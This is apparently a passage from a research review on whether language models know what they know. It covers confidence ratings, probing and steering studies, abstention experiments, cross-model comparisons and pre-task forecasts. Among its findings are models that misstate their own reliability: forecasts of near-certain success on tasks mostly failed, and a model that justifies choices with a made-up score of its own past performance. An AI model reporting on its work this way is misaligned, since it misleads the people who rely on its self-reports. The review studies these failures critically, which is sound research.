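Kumaran repeated the experiment with four models that write out their reasoning before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. Each model answered four sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam. The gap for ratings was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16.

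The remainder test is much weaker for these models. Token probability was available in only seven combinations, and in four of them the rating predicted correctness better than token probability did. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.70 for the rating and 0.54 for token probability. Because written reasoning makes the final tokens nearly certain, subtracting their probability leaves plenty of information about correctness in the rating. The results for reasoning models therefore replicate the gap but do little to decide between the two accounts.

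### Probing and steering

Researchers need access to a model's activations to look for a readiness to commit inside it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations, and the later layers turn them into the next word.

A probe is a simple formula for reading some property from the activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at one token, a linear probe computes

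$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit labelled examples, such as right and wrong answers. They then test the probe on new examples. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, and the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the property.

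Steering tests for an effect by changing the activations. Researchers often take the average activations in high-confidence cases and subtract the average in low-confidence cases. They then add a multiple of this difference, $v$, while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

If the ratings rise when $\alpha$ is positive and fall when it is negative, changes along $v$ can influence them. That doesn't prove that the model relies on $v$ in ordinary use, or that $v$ represents only confidence, since the two groups of cases may differ in other ways. A large change in almost any direction can also disturb a model's output, so careful experiments include random directions or neighbouring tokens as controls.

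### When the model forms its rating

A model might work out its confidence while answering, or only when asked for a rating. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then the request for a rating. Such models process text from left to right, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows it.

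Steering at the line break could raise or lower the ratings, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, just before the model writes its rating, had the strongest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. This suggests that the model stores something about its confidence at the line break and uses it later.

The activations at the line break might have represented the content of the answer instead. To check, the researchers took these activations from a question whose answer the model had rated low and inserted them into one whose answer it had rated high. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings changed the rating much less, so the inserted activations carried confidence from one question to another.

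The researchers also blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. When they stopped the final colon from drawing on the question and answer, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. When they stopped the colon from drawing on the line break, up to 21% changed. The model therefore doesn't seem to reassess the answer from scratch when it writes the rating.

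But even the second kind of blocking did not change most ratings, and with a longer prompt it had no more effect than the control. In those cases, the information may have travelled through the many tokens in between. The paper therefore describes storage at the line break as the main route, but not the only one. Similar experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small gave broadly similar results.

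Six measures of token probability together accounted for 10% of the variation in ratings, while activations at the line break accounted for 38%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect the model's evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, and not only how readily it produced the words. But the additional variation that the activations account for could come from good judgement or from bias. The June experiment suggests that much of it doesn't help to identify right answers.

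Their results also show a limit of probing. Probes detected information about correctness and confidence at several tokens where steering had no effect, including the token right after the line break. If the researchers had used only probes, they could have concluded that the model used the information at all of these tokens.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In the June study, Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer, before the model received the request to commit or abstain. A probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. In Gemma 3 27B the figures were 0.95 and 0.64. Gemma 4's activations also fell into two distinct clusters along the decision probe's direction. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld.

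This is strong evidence that the decision is largely settled by the time the model has answered, but weaker evidence that the model represents commitment rather than truth. The model computes its later decision from nearly the same text, so a good enough probe could predict that decision almost perfectly, but no probe can find knowledge about correctness that the model doesn't have.

Kumaran's control, a probe on the last word of the question, predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. But the answer options came after that word, so the control can't show how much of the signal arose from reading the options and how much from choosing an answer.

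The probes for decision and correctness also pointed in nearly unrelated directions. In Gemma 4, the cosine between them was −0.01, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern for accuracy and stated confidence. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly across 50 attempts, and another predicted its stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has useful information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

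A cosine near zero is less informative than it seems. In a space with several thousand dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Perpendicular probes can also still give related readings. For example, a probe that uses only one activation is perpendicular to a probe that uses only another, but their readings match if the two activations always rise and fall together. The cosine also depends on how one defines the directions. When Miao and Ungar compared average activations instead of probe weights, the cosine in layer 21 was 0.26.

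The cosine of 0.26 came from a prompt that asked only for confidence. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning that activations typical of high confidence resembled those typical of low accuracy. Miao and Ungar therefore suggest asking for the rating in a separate run.

Miao and Ungar's steering experiments show that the confidence direction can change ratings. On mathematics problems, Mistral 7B's average stated confidence was 65%. It fell to 23% under the strongest negative steering and rose to 99% under the strongest positive steering. They describe building such directions by pairing each question with eleven prompts that called for different levels of confidence. The direction may therefore partly represent following an instruction to sound sure rather than judging an answer to be right.

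Cacioli thinks findings like these point to a "readout failure", in which the model has the information but the rating doesn't convey it. The evidence is strongest in small models. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the activations separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the ratings did. But in Gemma 4 31B, the correctness probe did no better than Kumaran's three external signals combined.

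*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that, on its main test set of questions about future events, a probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the model's stated probability did (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758). The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Forecasts stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time. But the probe was fit to known outcomes, and rescaling the stated probabilities on the same outcomes might have removed much of the difference in calibration. On a separate set of questions from Al Jazeera, the stated probabilities were much worse at separating right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.587.

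### Does confidence drive the decision to abstain?

The June study built on *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which appeared in March. In that paper, Kumaran and colleagues asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 64% to 69%.

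The token probability of GPT-4o's original answer predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easy it was to find relevant documents. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when this probability was about 77%. In all four models, stated confidence improved the prediction further, even though it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. That puzzling combination led to the June experiment.

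To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence. Without steering, it abstained on 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59% under low-confidence steering to 54% under high-confidence steering, so the extra answers were only slightly worse than the ones it would have given anyway.

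The swing in abstention is large, but less surprising given how the researchers chose the steering direction. They compared cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases where the preference was weak. A direction defined this way should change how often the model abstains, whether or not it represents confidence.

The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect passed through confidence and 26% through a change in how the model used confidence. They measured the change in confidence as the shift in probability from the abstain option to the best real answer. The model picks the option with the highest probability, so this measure is very close to the decision it is supposed to explain.

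Kumaran's later steering experiment avoids part of this difficulty. Kumaran found the direction by comparing Gemma 4's activations just after answers with high and low stated confidence, when the model had no option to abstain, and then removed the part of the direction shared with token probability. Steering the model towards low confidence along what remained still made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with.

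This result supports a causal link between the activations behind stated confidence and the decision to abstain. But the experiment used only one model and 200 test questions, and it compared steered trials with unsteered ones, not with trials steered along random directions. Kumaran didn't attempt it in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate cleanly (cosine of about 0.80).

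The March study also tested whether models could follow an explicit rule to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but far more often than the rule required. At a threshold of 46%, it abstained about half the time even when its token probability was 80%. Gemma 3 27B largely ignored the original instruction, but 13 of 20 rewordings made it abstain on more than 80% of the questions when the threshold was 100%.

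### Circuits that raise ratings

A circuit is a set of components and connections inside a model that together produce some behaviour. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that raise the ratings of wrong answers in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have about three billion parameters each. Each model answered a factual question, then rated its own answer from 0 to 99.

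To find the circuits, the researchers replaced wrong answers in the prompt with the true ones and measured how this changed the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. They kept the cases in which the true answer greatly reduced that preference, then traced the components responsible. Most were in the middle and later layers, and largely the same ones appeared for three sets of questions. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed between 74% and 79% of the preference for high numbers.

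It is strange that a true answer should get a lower rating than a false one, and a control experiment with Qwen helps to explain it. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect", but the correct answer was "politician". The researchers also tried "priest", which is plausible but wrong, and "board game", which is absurd. Across many questions, these were the average changes in the preference for high numbers:

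| Replacement for the model's answer | Change |
|---|---|
| True answer | −8.5 |
| True answer in other words | −8.2 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.7 |
| Unrelated phrase | −8.7 |

Any replacement lowered the rating by about the same amount, so this circuit doesn't detect whether an answer is true. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it makes the model confident in its own answer. That fits Kumaran's idea of commitment, but a simpler possibility is that the circuit responds to how probable an answer is, since the model's own answer is usually the one it gives the highest probability.

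The selection of cases also limits the conclusion. In other cases, where the true answer raised the rating, none of the ten most important components were the same. These models may therefore have a separate pathway that responds to correct answers. The circuit that inflates ratings only partly explains the ratings these models give.

Weakening the circuit made the ratings much better calibrated. On one set of questions, steering reduced Llama's ECE from 0.57 to 0.02. But ratings can have a low ECE and still not separate right answers from wrong ones, and Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC for the adjusted ratings. A slightly weaker adjustment had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), so the stronger one probably erased some useful differences between the ratings of right and wrong answers. Platt scaling calibrated the ratings at least as well, with an ECE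 of 0.008, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

### What numeric self-reports measure more generally

People also ask models to rate states other than confidence, including their mood. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested such ratings in eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After each turn of a conversation, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, then removed the question before the conversation continued.

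The researchers also checked the probes without using the ratings. When they steered a model along a probe's direction, another model could usually tell which response sounded, for example, happier or more focused, with a median accuracy of 82% (chance is 50%). The probes also responded as expected when the researchers instructed a model to express one of these states. These checks show that the probes track how a model expresses itself, which needn't involve any feeling.

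The ratings were only weakly related to probe readings taken before the question. Even in the combinations of model and state with a reliable positive link, those readings explained an average of only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. Readings taken after the question, just before the model answered, explained 13.6%. Some increase is unsurprising, because the model computes its rating from the activations at that point.

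The question itself also changed the readings, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous response changed them just as much, so the mention of feelings wasn't the cause. Someone who asks about a model's state during a conversation may therefore get a number that mostly reflects its state after the question.

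Steering along a probe's direction changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations, so models seem to use these activations when they answer. But the control with random directions, run on the two smallest Llama models, was less convincing, because only four of the eight effects tested were larger than those of all 20 random directions. The ratings were also not specific to the state they were supposed to report. In 23 of the 32 combinations, the rating was more strongly linked to the probe for a different state than to the probe for its own, and larger models did no better.

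Confidence ratings may be less vulnerable to this problem. In the experiments with Gemma 3 27B, the activations behind the rating were present before the request, and changing them changed the rating. Researchers can also check confidence ratings against an answer key, whereas they have no independent record of a model's wellbeing. Confidence ratings could still lack specificity, because a rating that responds to a model's activations may reflect something other than the quality named in the question.

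## Does a model know anything about itself beyond how hard the question is?

Suppose a model rates its answer about a famous president's birthplace at 95% and its answer about a medieval bishop's birthplace at 40%. The model could have learned from its training text that the question about the bishop is harder for anyone, without access to what it knows itself. Neither a high AUROC nor a high meta-d′ rules this out, because both are calculated for one model at a time.

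Comparing two models is a better test. If one model is confident about the bishop and another is not, and both are reporting their own knowledge, the confident one should be right more often. If both are only judging how hard the question looks, the confident one is just bolder and no more likely to know the answer.

### A shared scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026) made this comparison with 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. In their terms, a model has "individuated metacognition" if it can assess its own ability on a particular question without attempting it, and if a signal shared with other models doesn't fully explain that assessment. The six question sets cover general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The general knowledge questions come from SQuAD, which normally supplies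 a Wikipedia passage with each question. Moran and Whiting removed the passages and asked each model whether it could answer without one, yes or no.

They then used factor analysis, a method for finding out whether a few hidden scales can account for many sets of answers. In this small invented example, three models say whether they can answer six questions, listed from easiest to hardest:

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
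|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes |

Models A and B give different answers to four of the six questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.2. They could still rank the questions identically by difficulty, because A answers yes to all but the hardest question and B answers yes only to the easiest. Whenever they differ, A is the one that answers yes. Model C's disagreements with A and B go in both directions, so a difference in how readily the models answer yes can't explain them. C may have learned different things, or it may be answering at random.

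Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model's answer depends on a continuous estimate of how answerable the question is, and that the answer is yes when the estimate is above that model's cut-off. The correlation is close to 1 for A and B because all their disagreements go the same way. If it is high for most pairs of models, a single scale with a different cut-off for each model can reproduce most of the answers.

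On SQuAD, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The pattern was weaker on the law questions and MMLU-Pro, where the analysis suggested three or four scales, although Moran and Whiting think models that almost always give the same answer inflate that number. Moran and Whiting treat the mathematics and programming results as exploratory because the data violated the method's assumptions.

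A shared scale isn't necessarily a fault. The models' actual performance on SQuAD also fell largely along one scale, which accounted for about 68% of the variation. If models find the same questions hard, they should be unsure about the same questions. Moran and Whiting therefore checked whether the two scales put the questions in the same order. They repeated the check on "contentious" questions, those which between 10% and 90% of the models got right and between 10% and 90% said they could answer. These are the correlations between the two scales:

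| Question set | All questions | Contentious questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SciCode (programming) | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Most of the agreement came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong. Moran and Whiting suggest that confidence on the other questions followed surface cues such as length and vocabulary.

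Some of this drop is automatic, since removing the extremes weakens almost any correlation. If they had trimmed only one of the two scales, trimming alone could have lowered the correlation from 0.59 to 0.23 by cutting that scale's spread to about a third of its original size. They trimmed both, so each would have had to shrink less, and trimming may explain a good part of the drop. But the correlation hardly changed (0.36 against 0.34) when they asked models that had solved a MATH problem whether they could have solved it without the extra information.

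### Comparing models two at a time

The more direct test takes two models, A and B, and asks whether the difference in their confidence $C$ matches the difference in their performance $P$ from question to question. Moran and Whiting measured the match with a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, but the logic is easier to see with covariances:

$$\text{Cov}(C_A - C_B,\ P_A - P_B) = \underbrace{\text{Cov}(C_A, P_A) + \text{Cov}(C_B, P_B)}_{\text{each model predicts itself}} - \underbrace{\bigl[\text{Cov}(C_A, P_B) + \text{Cov}(C_B, P_A)\bigr]}_{\text{each model predicts the other}}.$$

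The result is positive only if the models' confidence fits their own performance better than it fits each other's. A sense of difficulty that predicts both models' performance equally well cancels out.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, both slightly higher than chance. Even this small effect disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy. Accuracy matters because if model A always answers no and always fails, every term in the formula that involves A is zero. Only B's ordinary ability to predict its own performance remains, and that could come entirely from judging how hard each question is. Among equally accurate models, Claude's yes-or-no answers predicted Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's own.

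A confidence rating that reflects only how hard a question is for models in general can still help identify which questions need checking. But it can't show which of two equally able models should answer, which is a problem for software that sends each question to the most confident model.

Pooling judgements from many models usually predicted a model's success better than asking that model alone. For seven combinations of model and question set, Moran and Whiting asked the model 20 times whether it could answer and used the share of yeses as the prediction. The average of one answer from every model was a better predictor in six of the seven and practically tied in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROCs were 0.75 for the group and 0.62 for Haiku's own answers. This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because averaging many models cancels out their individual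 errors, so the group could predict better even if each model knew something about itself.

The test could also miss modest self-knowledge because it only records yes or no, and a model that moves from 60% to 90% sure may say yes both times. Removing the passages probably made some SQuAD questions ambiguous, and a model can't predict success on a question with no clear answer.

### The exception in mathematics

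On the MATH questions, τ was higher, at 0.072, and it did not fall when the comparison included only models of similar accuracy. The signal came from pairs in which only one model had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, where the median τ was 0.129. Pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant effect.

The reason can be seen in the responses. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it first, then reported how the attempt had gone. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they want an assessment made before any attempt. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a useful rating, but it removes the study's best evidence that models can foresee their own success.

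One part of this explanation is puzzling. If both models in a pair try the problem, each attempt should provide some information about that model's own chances, and the difference in their confidence should still predict which one succeeds. Moran and Whiting found no significant evidence that it does. Perhaps the reasoning models answered yes so often that few differences remained to analyse, since Moran and Whiting report that nearly all the models were overconfident in mathematics.

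### Can another model predict success just as well?

A model with self-knowledge should also predict its own results better than an outsider can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. When the predictors were given the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, presumably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. When they were given only the questions, neither model had a clear advantage in predicting itself. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

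These percentages are a crude measure. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would do equally well. In a more informative experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past results of eight models, and trained separate copies on the results of one model each. The version trained on all eight was better at predicting every one of them, with an AUROC 0.04 higher on average. It had more examples to learn from, but most of them came from other models, so much of what makes an answer likely to be right must be common to all eight.

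A model might still contain private information that such comparisons hide. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using probes that predicted whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Each probe used activations from the end of the question, taken either from the target itself or from another model reading the same question. Over whole question sets, the target's own activations gave little or no advantage.

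But models of this size succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions. A probe on Llama's activations can therefore predict Gemma's success fairly well by detecting whether Llama knows the answer. Ashuach and colleagues removed this shortcut by testing the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations then predicted its success better than the other model's activations did, in every combination of model and question set. In mathematics they still had no advantage. This makes sense if the models remember somewhat different facts but find the same equations hard.

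The advantage was small. In a version that added a larger model as a possible source, the gain in AUROC on trivia was between 0.015 and 0.034 for the three original models. The reported percentages imply that their own probes reached AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The method also exaggerates the gain, because a probe in Llama that has learned to detect what Llama knows will make wrong predictions about Gemma on exactly the questions where the two models differ. The result is good evidence that the activations contain some private information about facts, but not that they contain much of it or that a model uses it when it rates itself.

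Studies of behaviour other than answering correctly also disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own responses. After training on the same data, each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that saw a record of their past behaviour made predictions that correlated at 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it predicted their behaviour from the same records. The models predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's.

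*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite result for explanations. Models predicted another model's behavior better from that model's own explanation of an answer than from the explanation of a different model that had given the same answer. This held even when the different model was stronger. An explanation can show how a model approaches a question without showing whether its answer is right, so this advantage may not carry over to confidence ratings.

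### Games that avoid self-reports

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, takes a different approach, adapted from research on animals. An animal can't say how sure it is, but it can skip a trial when it is uncertain. The corresponding test for language models is the Delegate Game:

1. The model answers a set of questions in an ordinary test, which shows what it gets right.
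2. In a new session, it sees 50 other questions and which of them a fictitious teammate got right.
3. It then sees questions from the original test. For each one it either answers or passes the question to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible for the team.

If a model can recognize which questions it is likely to get wrong, it should delegate the ones it got wrong in the ordinary test. Ackerman measured this with a partial correlation, the relationship between delegating a question and getting it wrong that remains after accounting for the topic, the type of answer, the question's length and, for science questions, its difficulty as rated by people. For models whose token probabilities were available, the analysis also accounted for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

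Many of the 17 models still delegated more of the questions they had got wrong, and newer models generally did so more consistently. But the highest partial correlation was 0.3, which is 9% of the remaining variation in a model's choices, and few models showed the effect on all four question sets. The choices were more closely related to how evenly the model had spread its token probabilities over the options in the ordinary test, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. This suggests that models act on an internal signal of uncertainty that is a poor guide to correctness. It also fits Kumaran's finding that confidence is more closely related to a model's commitment to its answer than to whether the answer is correct.

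Surface cues often had at least as much influence as this signal, and many were misleading. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

The reasons models gave for their choices were no more reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 justified some decisions by citing its score on the 50 earlier questions, although the prompt had not included that score. It gave the score as 22%, 36% and 64% in different responses.

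Ackerman's interim report, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, includes a control closer to the comparison between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the same earlier questions as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including which ones Sonnet had got right, and guessed whether Sonnet would answer each new question correctly. Gemini's guesses helped to predict which questions Sonnet delegated, but Sonnet's results in the ordinary test improved the prediction further. Grok 3's results fell just short of doing the same once the analysis included the surface cues.

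The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model gets a question it already answered in the ordinary test, but doesn't see that answer. The prompt says the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To comply reliably, the model must work out what it would have answered.

Models sometimes change their answers merely because the prompt is different. Ackerman therefore also ran a neutral version, in which the prompt says that the earlier response was lost and asks the model to choose again. If $r$ is the share of answers that change, the score is

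$$\frac{r_{\text{game}} - r_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - r_{\text{neutral}}}.$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game scores 0.5, about as well as the best models did.

A model could also change its answer by guessing, by picking an implausible option or by answering more erratically. Ackerman checked for all three, and only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 changed their answers more often than in the neutral version on both multiple-choice sets without showing signs of any of them. According to the second interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, when GPT-4o changed an answer to a factual question, it chose its original second choice 73% of the time. Picking at random among the other three options would give 33%.

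A sense of difficulty can't explain this result, because knowing that a question is hard doesn't reveal which option the model chose. But different models often choose the same wrong option, so an outsider might also be able to guess the earlier answer. A useful control would be to tell GPT-4o that another model's answer was wrong and see whether it avoids that answer equally often. Models also changed their answers more often when they had originally been uncertain. This is odd, because if they were recalling or simulating their earlier answers, the confident ones should have been easiest to avoid.

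Ackerman acknowledges that the controls may have missed some surface cues, and that developers may have trained some models to know which kinds of question they are bad at. A model might also delegate without any self-assessment, because the symbol for delegating is a more probable next word than any answer. To test this, Ackerman had several models decide whether to delegate before they were allowed to answer. The effect shrank but generally remained.

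### Forecasts before a task

For a task that takes many steps, a forecast of success is most useful before the work begins, when it can still prevent wasted effort. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before making the forecast. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models made better forecasts, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

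In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues made each model nine job offers in a row, with tasks chosen so that the model could solve about half of them. The model could decline any offer. It earned a dollar for each task it solved and lost a dollar for each one it failed. After seeing its own failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from accepting most offers to accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do.

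*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 longer tasks that required changes to several files of a software project. Before each attempt, a copy of the model that could read the project but not run or edit anything estimated the chance that the model would succeed. These forecasts had AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's average forecast was 99%, but it completed only 22% of the tasks. Copies that reviewed the finished work were slightly worse at separating successes from failures, but with 100 tasks the differences could easily be due to chance.

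The forecasts were also very similar across models. If any forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. The models were mostly optimistic about the same tasks, so asking a second model for a forecast would have provided little protection against overconfidence.

A model's confidence can depend on the role it is told to play. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, researchers told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as an expert, a layperson or someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' confidence followed stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same.

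A general sense of difficulty could easily produce an AUROC of 0.6. Neither Barkan and colleagues nor Kaddour and colleagues show that a model's forecasts fit its own performance better than they fit another model's.

### Do the findings conflict?

Ackerman controls for different things than Moran and Whiting do, so their conclusions may conflict less than they seem to. Ackerman removes the influence of visible features such as topic and length. Moran and Whiting remove everything that the models' confidence has in common. Suppose the bishop's name is rare in the text that all models learn from. The question about the bishop may then be much harder for every model than another question of the same length and topic. A model that delegates it will appear to have self-knowledge in Ackerman's analysis, but the same behaviour is counted as shared difficulty in Moran and Whiting's. The estimate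 of how many people would know the answer accounts for only part of this difference, since people and models can find different things obscure.

The studies also measure different responses. Ackerman asked the models directly how confident they were and compared these reports with the models' choices in the game. The reports usually followed surface cues more closely than the choices did, and followed the model's earlier uncertainty less closely. Moran and Whiting analysed only what models said about themselves, so they may have missed information that affects a model's choices but not its stated rating.

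Most plausibly, models have a little private information about which facts they know, and it has some influence on what they do, but their ratings reflect very little of it. The claim that this information is private has the weakest support, because it rests mainly on small differences between probes in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Researchers could test it in larger models by adding the other models' results on each question to the analysis of the Delegate Game. If a model's own past errors still predicted which questions it delegated, difficulty shared among models could not fully explain its choices.

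## Does reasoning before the rating make it better?

Most leading models now produce a chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. If a model's ratings reflect little of the information stored in the model, the trace might improve them by providing more text to base them on.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, illustrate how this could work. They interrupted a model at many points in its reasoning and had it state its answer and confidence each time. It always gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes". Its stated confidence rose after it wrote that Cleisthenes had created the council of 500, fell when it brought up Pericles as a possible answer, and rose again when it ruled him out.

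But a reasoning trace can also favor one answer from start to finish. Each further sentence then makes that answer look better supported, even if it is wrong. GPT-4 rated every arithmetic answer 100%, including the wrong ones, after step-by-step reasoning of this kind.

### Better reasoning without better ratings

*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* (Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 17 models in five series, that give evidence of harm. Larger models reasoned better but were not reliably better at telling their right inferences from their wrong ones, and in some series the smallest models did this better than larger ones. A measure such as AUROC rises with ability even for an ideal self-monitor, so equal scores across model sizes would mean that the larger models were using less of the available information.

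Sha and colleagues attribute the problem to the larger models' traces, which are long and deterministic, meaning they vary little. Such traces improve performance but hinder self-evaluation. The researchers' main causal evidence is that small models acquired the same weakness when trained on large models' traces, a method called distillation.

This is better evidence than comparing large and small models, which differ in much more than their reasoning. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the trace on the rating, because a distilled model also answers differently. If it no longer makes the mistakes that were easiest to spot, its remaining mistakes will be harder to identify.

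People face a similar trade-off. *The Cognition/Metacognition Trade-Off*, a study with 102 university students, examines the strategy of gathering evidence until it reaches a fixed level. This strategy gives the fastest decisions for a given accuracy, but it makes confidence less accurate because the evidence varies less from one decision to the next. A model could have the same difficulty if its traces always end in an equally tidy derivation, although this is only an analogy.

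### Evidence that reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model reasoned about a question, reasoned about its confidence, and then chose one of ten classes from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. These are the results for three pairs on TriviaQA and on NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous factual questions:

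| Questions | Family | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| | GLM-4 | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.675 | 0.777 |
| | EXAONE | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5 | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| | GLM-4 | 0.246 | 0.209 | 0.643 | 0.721 |
| | EXAONE | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.721 | 0.743 |

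The reasoning model in the Qwen2.5 row is R1-Distill-Qwen. In all three pairs, the reasoning model was less accurate than the ordinary one on NonambigQA, so greater ability doesn't explain the gains. But the gains in AUROC are modest, averaging 0.03 or 0.04 for each pair across all six question sets. Much of the benefit is therefore better calibration, which rescaling could also have provided.

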